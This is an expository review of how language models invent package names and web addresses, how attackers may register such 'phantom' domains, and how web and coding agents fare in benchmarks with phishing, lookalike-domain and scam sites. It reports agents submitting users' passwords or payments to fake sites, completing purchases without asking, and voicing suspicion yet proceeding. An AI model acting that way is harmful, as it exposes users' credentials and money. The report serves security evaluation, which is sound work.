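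Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, had trouble deciding which words were package names. The first version of their detector mistook words in ordinary sentences, such as "github" and "python", and abbreviations in import lines, such as "np", for package names. It still found suspect names in 79% of runs after all the allowed retries. Searching only code reduced the figure to 57%, and adding a table of 24 import names and a software update reduced it to 30%. The prompts changed somewhat between versions, so the exact effect of each fix is uncertain, but measurement error probably accounted for more than half of the apparent problem.

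### Where the names come from

Spracklen and colleagues call the causes of package hallucination an open question. The proposed explanations differ in how much evidence they have.

One explanation for invented package names is that models build them from parts of real ones. *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, by Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro, describes a test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 web programming tasks. Most answers contained no invented names. The errors clustered in tasks that called for several new libraries at once, where a model might invent two to four names. Park thinks that when a model's training data contains no suitable package, the model joins words that fit the request, in the style of existing names.

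In one example of this pattern from Churilov's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which doesn't exist, alongside the real `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. OpenTelemetry, a monitoring project, owns the `@opentelemetry` prefix. Park's own examples are weaker evidence. A language model also wrote his tasks, and at least one name he explains as a blend appears among the task topics, so the models may have copied it from the prompt.

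The edit distances that Spracklen and colleagues measured are consistent with blending. Of 76,489 hallucinated Python names, only 13.4% were one or two edits from a real package and 48.6% were at least six edits away, so most were clearly not misspellings. By contrast, about half of the names that all five of Churilov's models invented are a single edit from a registered name. PyPI grew by half between the two studies, which brings any name closer to a real one, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The most widely shared errors seem to be slight distortions of real names, while the many names that only one model produces are freer inventions.

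Some invented names come from another programming language. Among the hallucinated Python names, 8.7% were real packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, and only 0.8% were real packages on any of eight other registries. Only 133 names, or 0.17%, belonged to packages that had been deleted after the models were trained, fewer than Spracklen and colleagues had expected.

A second explanation is that models mistake module names for package names, for example by putting the module name PIL in an install command. When an import name belonged to a real package, Churilov excluded it from the invented names only if no model had also used it in an install command. He doesn't report how many of the remaining names came from this mistake.

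Churilov also suggests that models from competing companies invent the same wrong names because they were trained on some of the same text. If many web pages call a package by its module name or a nickname, every company that collects those pages trains its model on the same mistake. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the largest overlap, sharing 344 (34%) of the 1,005 names that either had invented, compared with an average of 22% for all pairs. But Haiku and Sonnet, which come from one company and presumably learned from much of the same text, overlapped by less than 18%. Shared text may therefore explain the common names, but it doesn't predict which models will make the same mistakes. Churilov cannot separate its effect from that of naming habits that models pick up independently.

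Lack of information only partly explains why a model writes down a doubtful name instead of admitting that it knows no suitable package. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether names were valid Python packages, three were right more than 75% of the time, including on names they had invented themselves. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models programming requests that nobody could fulfil, many of them involving packages or features that don't exist. In 19% of the responses they classed as hallucinations, the model warned of the problem and then wrote the code anyway. Incentives may also play a part. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question.

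### Search tools, leaked prompts and newer models

Churilov's models answered from memory. A coding agent can also search the web, consult documentation or see an installation fail, so his rates apply to the model alone, not the whole agent. Park found that coding agents made roughly half as many errors as models alone. However, he tested the agents by hand on only the ten tasks where the models had done worst, and tasks chosen for bad results tend to go better the second time even if nothing has changed.

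The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may also have seen them in training. That would lower the measured rates. Churilov wrote no new prompts to test this. In 2024 the Stack Overflow questions produced a higher rate than the machine-written prompts in 29 of the 30 runs, but in 2026 they produced a lower rate for all five models. This reversal would fit exposure in training, but the change of method could also have caused it, because many Stack Overflow questions need no package and the earlier study pressed models to name one.

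In 2026, all five models still made errors in a larger share of mentions on topics that were new in 2023 than on older topics, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, even though they had presumably all trained on text from 2023 and later. A likely reason is that less has been written about newer packages. If so, even models with recent training data will keep making more errors on the newest libraries.

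The results for two of the five models have specific caveats. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Some responses from DeepSeek's service during the same period listed the model as a V4 version, so the figures for V3.2 may partly describe its successor.

Newer models have since overtaken all five, and there appear to be no published package hallucination rates for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The nearest substitute is AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer. Its main measure of guessing is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis put this share at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini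 4 Argon at 4%.

These figures can't be converted into package hallucination rates. They cover only questions that a model cannot answer, and a model that knows nearly every package it needs could guess whenever it doesn't know one and still invent few names. A programming task also encourages guessing more than a quiz does, because the code won't run without some name in the import line. But current models differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess on this test, so the narrow range that Churilov found in April may not hold for their successors.

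The rates also leave out names that the model gets from someone else. Dasu and colleagues put nonexistent package names into the request itself, as a user might after reading a bad tutorial. The 17 models they tested, some of them from 2026, accepted the invented names on 94% of npm prompts and 63% of PyPI prompts, though the npm figure is based on only twelve names. Larger size helped little, as the five largest models still accepted 87%. The models did much better with misspellings of real packages, accepting only 14%.

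Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2. In Churilov's study, 2.93% of its JavaScript package mentions were hallucinated. In the test by Dasu and colleagues, it accepted all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages that the user named, and in one case it also supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip for the package.

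## How often models invent web addresses

A single lookup shows whether PyPI or npm has a package under a given name. Web addresses are harder to check because a model can invent any of their several parts, and the danger depends on which part is wrong. The bank in the earlier example has its real site at northbank.example. If a model invents the path in northbank.example/replace-card, the bank's own server returns an error page. If it invents the subdomain in cards.northbank.example, the address doesn't work, and normally only the bank can change that. But if it invents northbank-cards.example, the registrable domain is made up, and under an ordinary ending such as .com anyone could buy it.

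### Two million addresses for 913 brands

The largest study of such addresses is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filters. Unit 42 used software to research the products and portals of 913 brands and write 685,339 prompts about them, about 750 per brand. It gave these prompts to two small, cheap, unnamed models, a "mini" model from April 2025 and a "lite" model from June 2025, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5.

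The answers contained 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455 (37%) led nowhere. Threat databases already listed 13,229 (0.61%) as malicious. Another 41,313 (1.9%) counted as high-risk, a category that includes parked domains, which have an owner but no real site.

| | Mini model | Lite model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead addresses | 44.6% | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| Known malicious addresses | 0.64% | 0.56% | 0.61% |
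| Dead addresses with an invented path | 56.6% | about 35% | 49.7% |
| Dead addresses with an invented subdomain | about 37% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| Dead addresses with an invented domain | about 6.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% |

The last three rows are shares of the dead addresses, and the entries marked "about" follow from Unit 42's other figures.

The 37% doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a dead address, because Unit 42 designed its prompts to provoke inventions. They exploit models' tendency to accept false premises and fill gaps with official-sounding detail. The published examples ask for a payment test system, an administrator's dashboard and a billing portal, which companies seldom advertise. Unit 42 also discarded every answer in which the model gave no address or admitted that it didn't know. It counted each different address once, so a correct login page given a thousand times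 counted the same as an invention given once, which probably raises the share of inventions.

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output more predictable, helped little. The share of dead addresses was 34.6% at the lowest temperature, 32.5% at the middle one and 43.1% at the highest. As with package names, the invented address is often the model's most probable answer.

The 0.61% is the share of addresses that were malicious, which models may have learned rather than invented. Unit 42 calls these addresses hallucinated, but an address on a threat list must have existed already. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) suggests that training data is contaminated with scam sites. In that study, four models from 2024 included a malicious address in 4.24% of the code samples they wrote for ordinary-looking programming requests. Seven models from 2025 did so in 12.9% to 47.3% of samples, but on 1,377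 prompts selected because they had already led all four older models to produce malicious addresses. These figures are shares of code samples, so they can't be compared directly with Unit 42's share of addresses.

### From 809,455 dead addresses to 250,000 domains

Several dead addresses can share one domain. For example, admin.northbank-cards.example and northbank-cards.example/login both belong to northbank-cards.example. Unit 42 cut each dead address down to its registrable domain, removed duplicates, and put the unregistered ones on a watch list. It reports about 250,000 of these phantom domains, or 274 per brand.

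The study's figure of 250,000 unregistered domains conflicts with its breakdown of dead addresses. According to Unit 42, only 87,630 of those addresses had an invented registrable domain, and the other 721,825 had an invented path or subdomain on an existing domain. Each address contains just one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 unregistered domains. The study's figures are otherwise mostly consistent. The counts and percentages imply a total of 2.17 million addresses, which Unit 42 rounds down, and the rates for the two models combine to give the overall rates.

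Unit 42 most likely sorted the addresses by their shape, labelling any address with a path as an invented path whether or not its domain existed. According to the study, Unit 42 tested addresses by looking up their host names in the domain name system. An invented path on a working site could not fail that test, yet invented paths reportedly account for half the failures. The published examples also include addresses with subdomains and paths on a domain that was unregistered at the time.

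If this explanation is right, the 250,000 figure may be correct, but the 10.8% in the table greatly understates the share of dead addresses that an attacker could exploit. If Unit 42's definitions of the labels are right, there are at most 87,630 phantom domains, or 96 per brand. The lite model would then also be more dangerous than the mini model, even though a smaller share of its addresses are dead, because about 5.5% of all its addresses would have an invented domain, compared with 2.9% for the mini model.

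### Two postal domains on the watch list

Unit 42 watched for new registrations of domains on its list. On March 8, 2026, the models produced 13 addresses on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. The domain came up with both models and at all three temperatures. Twenty-three days later, on March 31, an attacker registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details, identity documents and one-time passwords. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day. It named the attacker's software Montana Empire, after the wording on the software's control panel.

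Unit 42 takes the 13 addresses as a sign that the models treated the domain as near-certain fact. But the study collected an average of nearly 2,400 different addresses per brand. If this brand was typical, the 13 made up about half of one percent of its addresses.

The second case involved another national postal service. On February 18, the models produced an administrator's address on a domain that combined the service's name with "app". The address appeared in five of the six combinations of model and temperature. An attacker registered the domain 51 days later, on April 10, and used it to offer a malicious Android app on a page with the postal service's colours and a fake 4.8-star rating.

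Unit 42 describes four more cases. In two of them, the same attacker registered domains imitating sports betting companies within 18 minutes of each other, 45 and 40 days after the models had produced them. The other two domains imitate banks, one in Europe and one in the United Arab Emirates. The study's summary gives lead times of 18 to 51 days between a model producing a domain and an attacker registering it, but the shortest in any case the study describes is 23 days.

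### Whether the attackers used a model

Unit 42 concludes that the marketplace attacker and Unit 42's own software both got the domain from a language model's prediction. Its evidence is that the attacker built the phishing site with an AI coding assistant, which left a project folder and session logs on the server. Unit 42 reports that the logs show the assistant copying shop pages and writing the site's server code and the messaging link that delivered stolen data, but it reports nothing in them about choosing a domain.

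The domain suggests a simpler explanation, ordinary typosquatting. Gurucul's *Montana Empire* (2026), a notice that lists the technical traces of the same campaign, shows that the domain is the marketplace's real name with one letter missing. A short name has only a handful of such misspellings, so an attacker doesn't need a model to find one. The attacker also used a second, unrelated domain with the correctly spelled brand as a subdomain, which doesn't require a model either. Unit 42's published prompts describe the marketplace only in general terms, so they don't show whether the model made the spelling mistake or copied it from the prompt.

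The other names are just as obvious. They add words such as "login", "business" and "app" to a brand, as attackers did long before AI assistants existed. An earlier Unit 42 count found 13,857 domains imitating brands among one month's registrations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020).

Both bank domains had been registered before. An attacker was using the Emirati one from April 1, 2025, about 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it and two months before the lite model came out. Unit 42 counts this as confirmation that people and models arrive at the same names. It is also evidence that an attacker can find such a name without those models. A model that produces a previously registered domain may even be recalling an old address. Expired domains are often re-registered. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*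 cites a count by the security company Infoblox of roughly 65,000 a day in the first half of 2026.

With enough guesses on both sides, some matches will happen by chance. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, found 114,034 attacker-made domains containing a brand name among those first seen between January and May 2026. WhatsApp accounts for 19,511 of them. The study attributes another 5,900 to Logitech because they contain "logi", which also matches every domain containing "login". Without these two groups, the other imitated brands average about 35 domains each, and the count leaves out misspellings such as the marketplace domain. Unit 42 had up to 274 guesses per brand, drawn from much the same vocabulary as the attackers' names, so a few matches across 913 brands would not be surprising.

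A fair test would compare the watch list with an equally long list made by simple rules, such as dropping a letter or adding "login", and count how many names on each list attackers later registered. Unit 42 reports no such comparison and doesn't say how many of its watched domains anyone registered. Outsiders can't easily run the test because Unit 42 doesn't name the models or most of the domains. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats Unit 42's claim without adding evidence.

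The cases show that models sometimes produce addresses that attackers later own, but not that attackers got those addresses from models. Unit 42 also gives no evidence that any victim reached these sites through an AI assistant. An agent that opens such an address faces the same risk however the attacker chose it. The attacker's method matters more for estimating how fast the problem will grow, since attackers who query models could deliberately register the addresses that models invent most often.

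### Asking for a login page

Ordinary questions can also produce wrong addresses. The security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using plain requests such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers named 97 different domains over several rounds. The right brand owned 64 (66%), unrelated businesses owned five, and 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive. Security Boulevard covered the test in July 2025 in *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns*.

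Netcraft's 34% is a share of the different domains the model gave, not of its answers, so it doesn't show that more than one user in three could be sent to a site the brand doesn't own, as Netcraft infers. If a model is asked for one brand's login page 100 times and gives the right domain 97 times and three different wrong ones, only 3% of its answers are wrong, but so are three of the four domains. Netcraft doesn't publish the number of answers or separate the unregistered domains from the parked ones, which already have owners. It reports worse results for credit unions and regional banks than for global brands, probably because less text about them reaches the training data. Like Unit 42, Netcraft sells protection against the problem it measured.

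In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) found much lower rates for programming questions. They put 104,782 questions, each in several wordings, to two GPT and two Llama models and extracted the web addresses from the generated code. Where a site didn't respond, they checked with the domain seller GoDaddy whether its domain was available. Between 1.67% and 3.35% of the domains, depending on the model, were invented or had expired.

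The expired domains are a different kind of mistake, because the model gives an address that was correct until its owner let it lapse. One had belonged to a JavaScript library whose npm package still had 433 downloads a week. Anyone who bought that domain would also get traffic from people who had never used a model.

Li and Gao also found that an invented path can be dangerous on a shared platform. On github.com, where programmers publish code, the first part of the path is an account name, and anyone can register an unclaimed one. Between 5.8% and 18% of the GitHub accounts in the models' answers didn't exist, a higher share than for domains. The models did worst with plug-ins for GitHub's build service, which projects load by account and repository name: between 70% and 96% of those they suggested didn't exist.

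The four models rarely invented the same domains. The average overlap was 0.70%, which is evidence against Unit 42's suggestion that models converge on predictable names. In CircleID's *Phantom Squatting*, the computer science professor Nabil Benamar argues that independently trained models will make the same guess because addresses follow patterns. But his example, company.com/docs, is on the company's own domain, so nobody else could claim it. Prompts may explain part of the difference, because a question about one brand's billing portal leaves less room for variety than an open programming question.

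### Models that search the web

Search should help, since a model can copy an address from the results instead of recalling one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* by checking the addresses that ten systems with search cited as sources. If an address was dead, they checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had once existed. If they found no copy, they counted the address as hallucinated, although the archive is incomplete and some of these pages may have been real.

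By this measure, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses were hallucinated, and 5% to 18% were dead, either because they were hallucinated or because they had stopped working. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates in its "deep research" mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. Of the addresses OpenAI's equivalent cited, 10.1% were dead, but about two thirds of those had once worked. Four other OpenAI systems apparently invented every dead address they cited. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems blend patterns from the pages they retrieve, while others cite only pages they have opened, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

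The lower of these rates are close to those Churilov found for package names, but most of the risk is different. Citations usually link to a specific page within a site, so many of the invented addresses are probably missing pages on real domains, which outsiders can't register. The study doesn't report how many of the domains were invented.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking their own addresses. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

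Even the rates below 1% are poor evidence about phantom domains, because the tool labels an address dead or hallucinated only if a server responds with a 404. An unregistered domain has no server, so the connection fails and the tool marks the address "unknown". That label covered 10% to 20% of the final addresses, most of them on working sites that block automated visitors, and none of them count towards those rates. Once an attacker registers the domain and puts up a page, the tool reports the address as live.

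Search can also return a phishing page that already exists. When Netcraft asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to a fake copy of it on Google's free website service. The page's registrable domain was google.com, which no reputation list would block. *MalURLBench* (2026) tests how models handle deceptive links that others supply.

All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. None reports how often a current model with search opens an invented domain during an ordinary task, which is the figure that would matter most to someone using an agent today.

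### Why reputation lists miss new domains

Web filters rely heavily on reputation, the record of what a domain has done before, and a newly registered domain has none. In Unit 42's cases, malicious pages appeared within hours of registration, and the marketplace attacker had prepared the phishing site beforehand. Attackers can delay detection further by showing automated scanners a harmless page or by putting a CAPTCHA, a test meant to exclude machines, in front of the malicious one.

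Mashood and Nabeel studied domains that at least five scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security tools, had flagged as malicious. Of the attacker-made domains with a usable registration date, 7.4% had appeared on VirusTotal within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week. The median delay was 60 days. Some domains probably sat unused for part of that time, so they may have been able to do harm for a shorter period. But the data exclude domains that the scanners never caught.

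Unit 42 writes that a fresh phantom domain can't be told apart from a legitimate new one, but newness is a warning sign. In an older article, Unit 42 advises companies to block newly registered domains or watch them closely. Blocking them would have stopped an agent from opening either postal domain on its first day, but it would also have blocked legitimate new sites. For the two bank domains, the result would depend on whether the filter measured a domain's age from its first registration or its latest.

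## Experiments with web agents shown deceptive links

Agents also get false addresses from other people, through emails, search results and the user's own instructions. Researchers test agents by showing them deceptive links and sites. The acceptance rate is the share of these that an agent accepts. Accepting means approving a link in writing in one study and entering a password or paying in another, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

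### Approving a link in writing

*MalURLBench*, published in January 2026, contains 61,845 disguised addresses of seven kinds of real malicious websites, including phishing, fraud and malware sites. The researchers wrote links for ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or checking the weather, and tested them on 12 models. Acceptance rates ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% for the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

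The disguised links had either a reassuring phrase or a familiar domain in the subdomain, path or parameters, as in attacker.example/this-is-the-official-site or www.google.com.attacker.example. Each link came with a sentence or two of ordinary text, such as an invitation to visit the "official tracking page" for a parcel. The researchers warned the model about possible attacks, asked it to judge the risk, and counted the link as accepted if the model approved it in its written verdict. Each model judged 3,150 of the 61,845 addresses, five times each.

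The lowest published rates are higher than those models' first results because the researchers tuned the links. When a model accepted fewer than about 10% of the links for a situation, they had another model rewrite those links, for up to ten rounds, to make the first model more likely to accept them. This raised the average acceptance rate from 14% to 32.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 23% to 36% for the larger Llama 3 model. The published rates for these models therefore apply to an attacker who can test and revise links on the same model.

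Larger models accepted fewer deceptive links. Before tuning, the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted 47% of links, twice the rate of the version with 70 billion. GPT-4o mini accepted about 90% and GPT-4o about 35%. Models accepted links with reassuring phrases more often than links with familiar domains (71.5% against 60.9%). They accepted weather links most often, at 82.9%, and accepted fewer links for food delivery and parcels, which can involve payments and home addresses. Links with subdomains of up to 20 characters were accepted more often than those with longer ones, but the length of the path or URL parameters made no difference.

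Agents accepted deceptive links under newer domain endings such as .link and .art more often than those under .com or .net. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to accept endings they often saw in training, but then .com and .net links should have been accepted more often. The test used only 21 websites with at least eight endings, so a few sites may account for the pattern.

*MalURLBench* has no legitimate links, so it can't distinguish a model that spots deception from one that rejects most links. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, had the lowest acceptance rate, which could be for either reason. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier. A more important limitation for lookalike names is that the registrable domain never resembles another name, so the benchmark doesn't test misspelled domains or homographs. It also scores a written verdict, which doesn't show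 what an agent with a browser would do. The researchers did have one agent, running on Qwen-Plus, open three of the malicious sites, but only to show that the disguised links work.

### Misspelled and homograph domains

An earlier test by some of the same researchers did include imitated domains. In *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025) had one agent recommend a fraudulent travel link and a second agent assess its risk. With GPT-4o mini, the second agent accepted misspelled or doubled versions of google.com in about 86% of runs and a version with a Cyrillic о in 60%. These averages cover ten runs of each attack under each of four sets of instructions. They are uncertain because the paper's text and results table contradict each other about one of the four sets.

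In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured what the agents did. They invented 15 services, such as banks and health portals, and gave each agent a user's account details. In the main test, the user supplied an address and asked the agent to sign in. Half of the 512 addresses were genuine. The others were false in one of eight ways, with 32 cases of each. The agents worked in a simulator that gave them the address, the page's text and its form fields, but no screenshots. An agent counted as accepting a false site if it submitted any of the user's details there.

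| Model | Misspelled domain | Homograph | Wrong ending | Real name used as a subdomain | Genuine logins not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.2% | 0% | 34.4% | 9.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 15.6% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.8% | 21.9% | 50.0% | 28.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.5% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
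| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.7% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 81.2% | 12.8% |

With only 32 cases, one case changes a rate by about three percentage points, and Sonnet's true rate could be several percent although its measured rate was zero. The overall acceptance rates, from 19.9% for Sonnet to 76.7% for Llama, also include cases that don't involve imitation. In one eighth of the false cases, the domain was correct but the connection was unencrypted, and every model submitted details in more than 80% of those.

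Homographs should have been easier than misspellings for these text-reading agents to spot, because lookalike characters have different character codes, but only Llama did clearly better on them. GPT-5-mini gave details away in exactly 12 of 32 cases whether the domain was misspelled, contained a lookalike character or was a numeric address with no name. The model probably often didn't examine the names, since examining them and sometimes misreading them would be unlikely to produce identical results for such different imitations.

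The effect of instructions supports this. In half of the cases, the researchers supplied the official domain and told the agent to compare it with the address, or gave the agent a tool that did so. Opus and Sonnet then submitted details in about 12% of the false cases. Almost exactly the same share of false cases had the correct domain but an unencrypted connection, so the models probably caught nearly every false name once they had the real one. Without that help, Sonnet submitted details in 23% to 31% of the false cases and Opus in 47% to 54%. The table averages over both conditions, so it understates how often an agent without the official domain would accept a false one.

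An agent that isn't given the official domain can't recall it from training either, because the services are fictional. It can notice that a misspelled domain doesn't match the service's name, but it has little reason to prefer one ending over another. That probably explains why wrong endings fooled the stronger models most often. The test is therefore more like visiting the website of a small regional bank than visiting PayPal's.

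Users' wording also affected disclosure. Every model except Llama made fewer disclosures when requests were urgent, such as one from a user about to board a flight, than when they were neutral. When the user asked the agent to check the address first, all seven models disclosed less, but Sonnet then failed to complete 52% of genuine logins, up from 1%.

In a second test, the agent had to sort an inbox containing one genuine or false message about an account, without being asked to sign in anywhere. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini disclosed nothing in the 16 homograph cases, while the two GPT models each disclosed information in two. Most models also left many genuine requests undone, which may have been the right choice given what the user had asked for. A third test gave the agents a genuine task and a source for the real address alongside the phishing message. They signed in at the real site without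 disclosing anything to the false one in at most 27.7% of cases. Opus never did this, but in 722 of 768 cases it referred the matter to the user, which many users would prefer.

This is the closest thing to a sound test of recent agents on homograph domains, but it is small and simulated. Chrome would probably have displayed many such names in Punycode, so the agent would have seen different text. No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on homograph domains in a working browser.

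People are also bad at spotting deceptive links. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), participants who saw only the browser's usual link preview fell for a misspelled PayPal domain 60% of the time, and for misspelled Microsoft and Google domains 90% of the time. The stronger models fell for misspellings far less often, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Fake shops and bank logins

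In 2025, the security company Guardio ran some of the first tests of a commercial AI browser, Perplexity's Comet. For *Scamlexity*, Guardio built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the browser to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet put the watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio gives no counts, so the test doesn't show how often Comet completes such purchases.

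The second test used a real phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo, which Google's Safe Browsing list had not flagged after several days online. The testers emailed a link to it from a new ProtonMail address unconnected to the bank. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking the address, invited the user to enter a password, and helped fill in the form. A person who would have distrusted the email might trust the page because the browser had opened it. Guardio later used the reasoning that an AI browser reveals as it works to refine scam pages against that browser. Comet was deceived by one in under four minutes, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*.

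*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use, found no published safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet as an agent and no outside testing. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. Such defences may do nothing against a phishing page, which can ask for a password just as a real login page does. Some attacks combine the two. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added deceptive login prompts to copies of real pages, so the attacks' high success rates don't show how often a false address alone would fool an agent.

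The password manager company 1Password published a broader test in February 2026. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios in which eight models used a simulated inbox, browser and password vault. Average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models earned credit for warnings as well as refusals, and many scenarios concern other mistakes, such as forwarding notes that contain passwords.

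In one scenario, a colleague's email linked to a document at an address that began like the company's own SharePoint site, but whose registrable domain belonged to an attacker. The average safety score was 13%. Opus 4.6 opened the link, fetched the user's real password from the vault and submitted it, and only then explained, correctly, that the address was a lookalike. When Meller's team repeated the scenario with general security advice, which included reading a link's domain from right to left before opening it, every model scored 100%. The models could evidently read the address correctly, but without the advice they usually didn't do so in time.

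In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with a working browser. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, and 53 legitimate sites, to run safely on their own computers. Each agent started on a site with an ordinary task, such as buying a product or booking a rental, and saw the address, a screenshot and a list of the page's elements. The researchers counted the agent as deceived if it made the payment or submitted the details that the scam was designed to obtain. They made sure a sign of fraud appeared before that point. About half of the original pages had none, so the researchers added one based on how the scam worked.

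Across 377 tasks per model, scam acceptance rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All six models completed at least 94% of the legitimate tasks, so the low rates don't reflect a general reluctance to act. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams involving a payment, but only 2% of those aimed at obtaining passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. On 120 sites whose main warning sign was the use of another company's brand, acceptance rates ranged from 12% to 25%. The most successful scams looked like ordinary businesses, with their own brand, a plausible domain to match and a normal-looking price.

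The address had little effect on the agents' decisions. When Wu and colleagues hid it from three of the models, acceptance rose by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Of the agents' warnings, 3.2% were based on the address alone, and almost all the others cited the page's content.

In two tests published about a month apart, GPT-5.6 Luna submitted details to 6% of the credential phishing sites in *ScamWorld* and 44% of the homograph domains in the test by Ahmed and colleagues. Differences between the tests help explain the gap. *ScamWorld*'s rebuilt scam sites contained other signs of fraud, and many imitated well-known companies. The fictional login pages in the homograph test were mostly identical to the genuine ones except for the address, and the user had told the agent to sign in there. A careful phishing site resembles these login pages more closely, because an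 attacker has no reason to leave clues on the page.

### Noticing a scam and continuing anyway

When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. This doesn't prove that the models had detected the fraud earlier, because the direct question prompts them to look for it. The agents' records are better evidence. In 220 of the 492 cases in which an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific problem with the site before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual and then paid it, even though the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rental.

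Agents that expressed concern but continued usually gave the user's request as their reason, sometimes treating a spending limit as approval of any fee below it. Other agents refused because the same request didn't cover the site's terms. Agents went ahead less often after noticing a suspicious domain than after noticing an added fee or a private payee.

Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request that some websites might be scams cut acceptance of scams by 24 percentage points across three models. It also cut completion of legitimate tasks by three percentage points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. Two models were also allowed to consult other websites, where they could have looked up the real company, but neither did in 100 attempts.

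Other researchers found similar behaviour with personal data. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* tested four agents carrying a wallet, a Social Security number and a password on 91 purpose-built scam sites. The researchers call the pattern "detection without defense", meaning that agents voiced suspicion but still failed to protect the data. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve recent models on plain websites with no hidden instructions. The sites could obtain sensitive data even from agents explicitly told not to share it. Neither study isolates the effect of a lookalike name, but both suggest that an agent's stated suspicion, or a general rule against sharing data, is not enough protection once the agent is on a false site.

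### Screenshots compared with page text

Agents that work only from screenshots can't see where a link leads. In an example from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a sign-in pop-up has a "Continue" button, but the page's code shows that the button downloads a malicious program. Agents that read only the code can misunderstand pages whose meaning depends on images, according to *Mind the Web* (2025).

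In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash followed injected instructions in 9 of 104 runs when it had only the page text and in 11 of 105 when it also had a screenshot. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the test included no agents that had only screenshots.

No study seems to have compared how agents that read screenshots and agents that read page text handle lookalike domains. The nearest evidence comes from *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), which tested a checking program rather than a browsing agent. The program reads text from images, page code and lists of page elements before it allows an action. Lookalike characters got past it every time unless it also checked the text's appearance. This fits the expectation that homographs are harder to spot in a picture, but the test was synthetic and did not measure how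 often agents that browse by screenshot accept lookalike domains.

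## Experiments with coding agents that fetch and install

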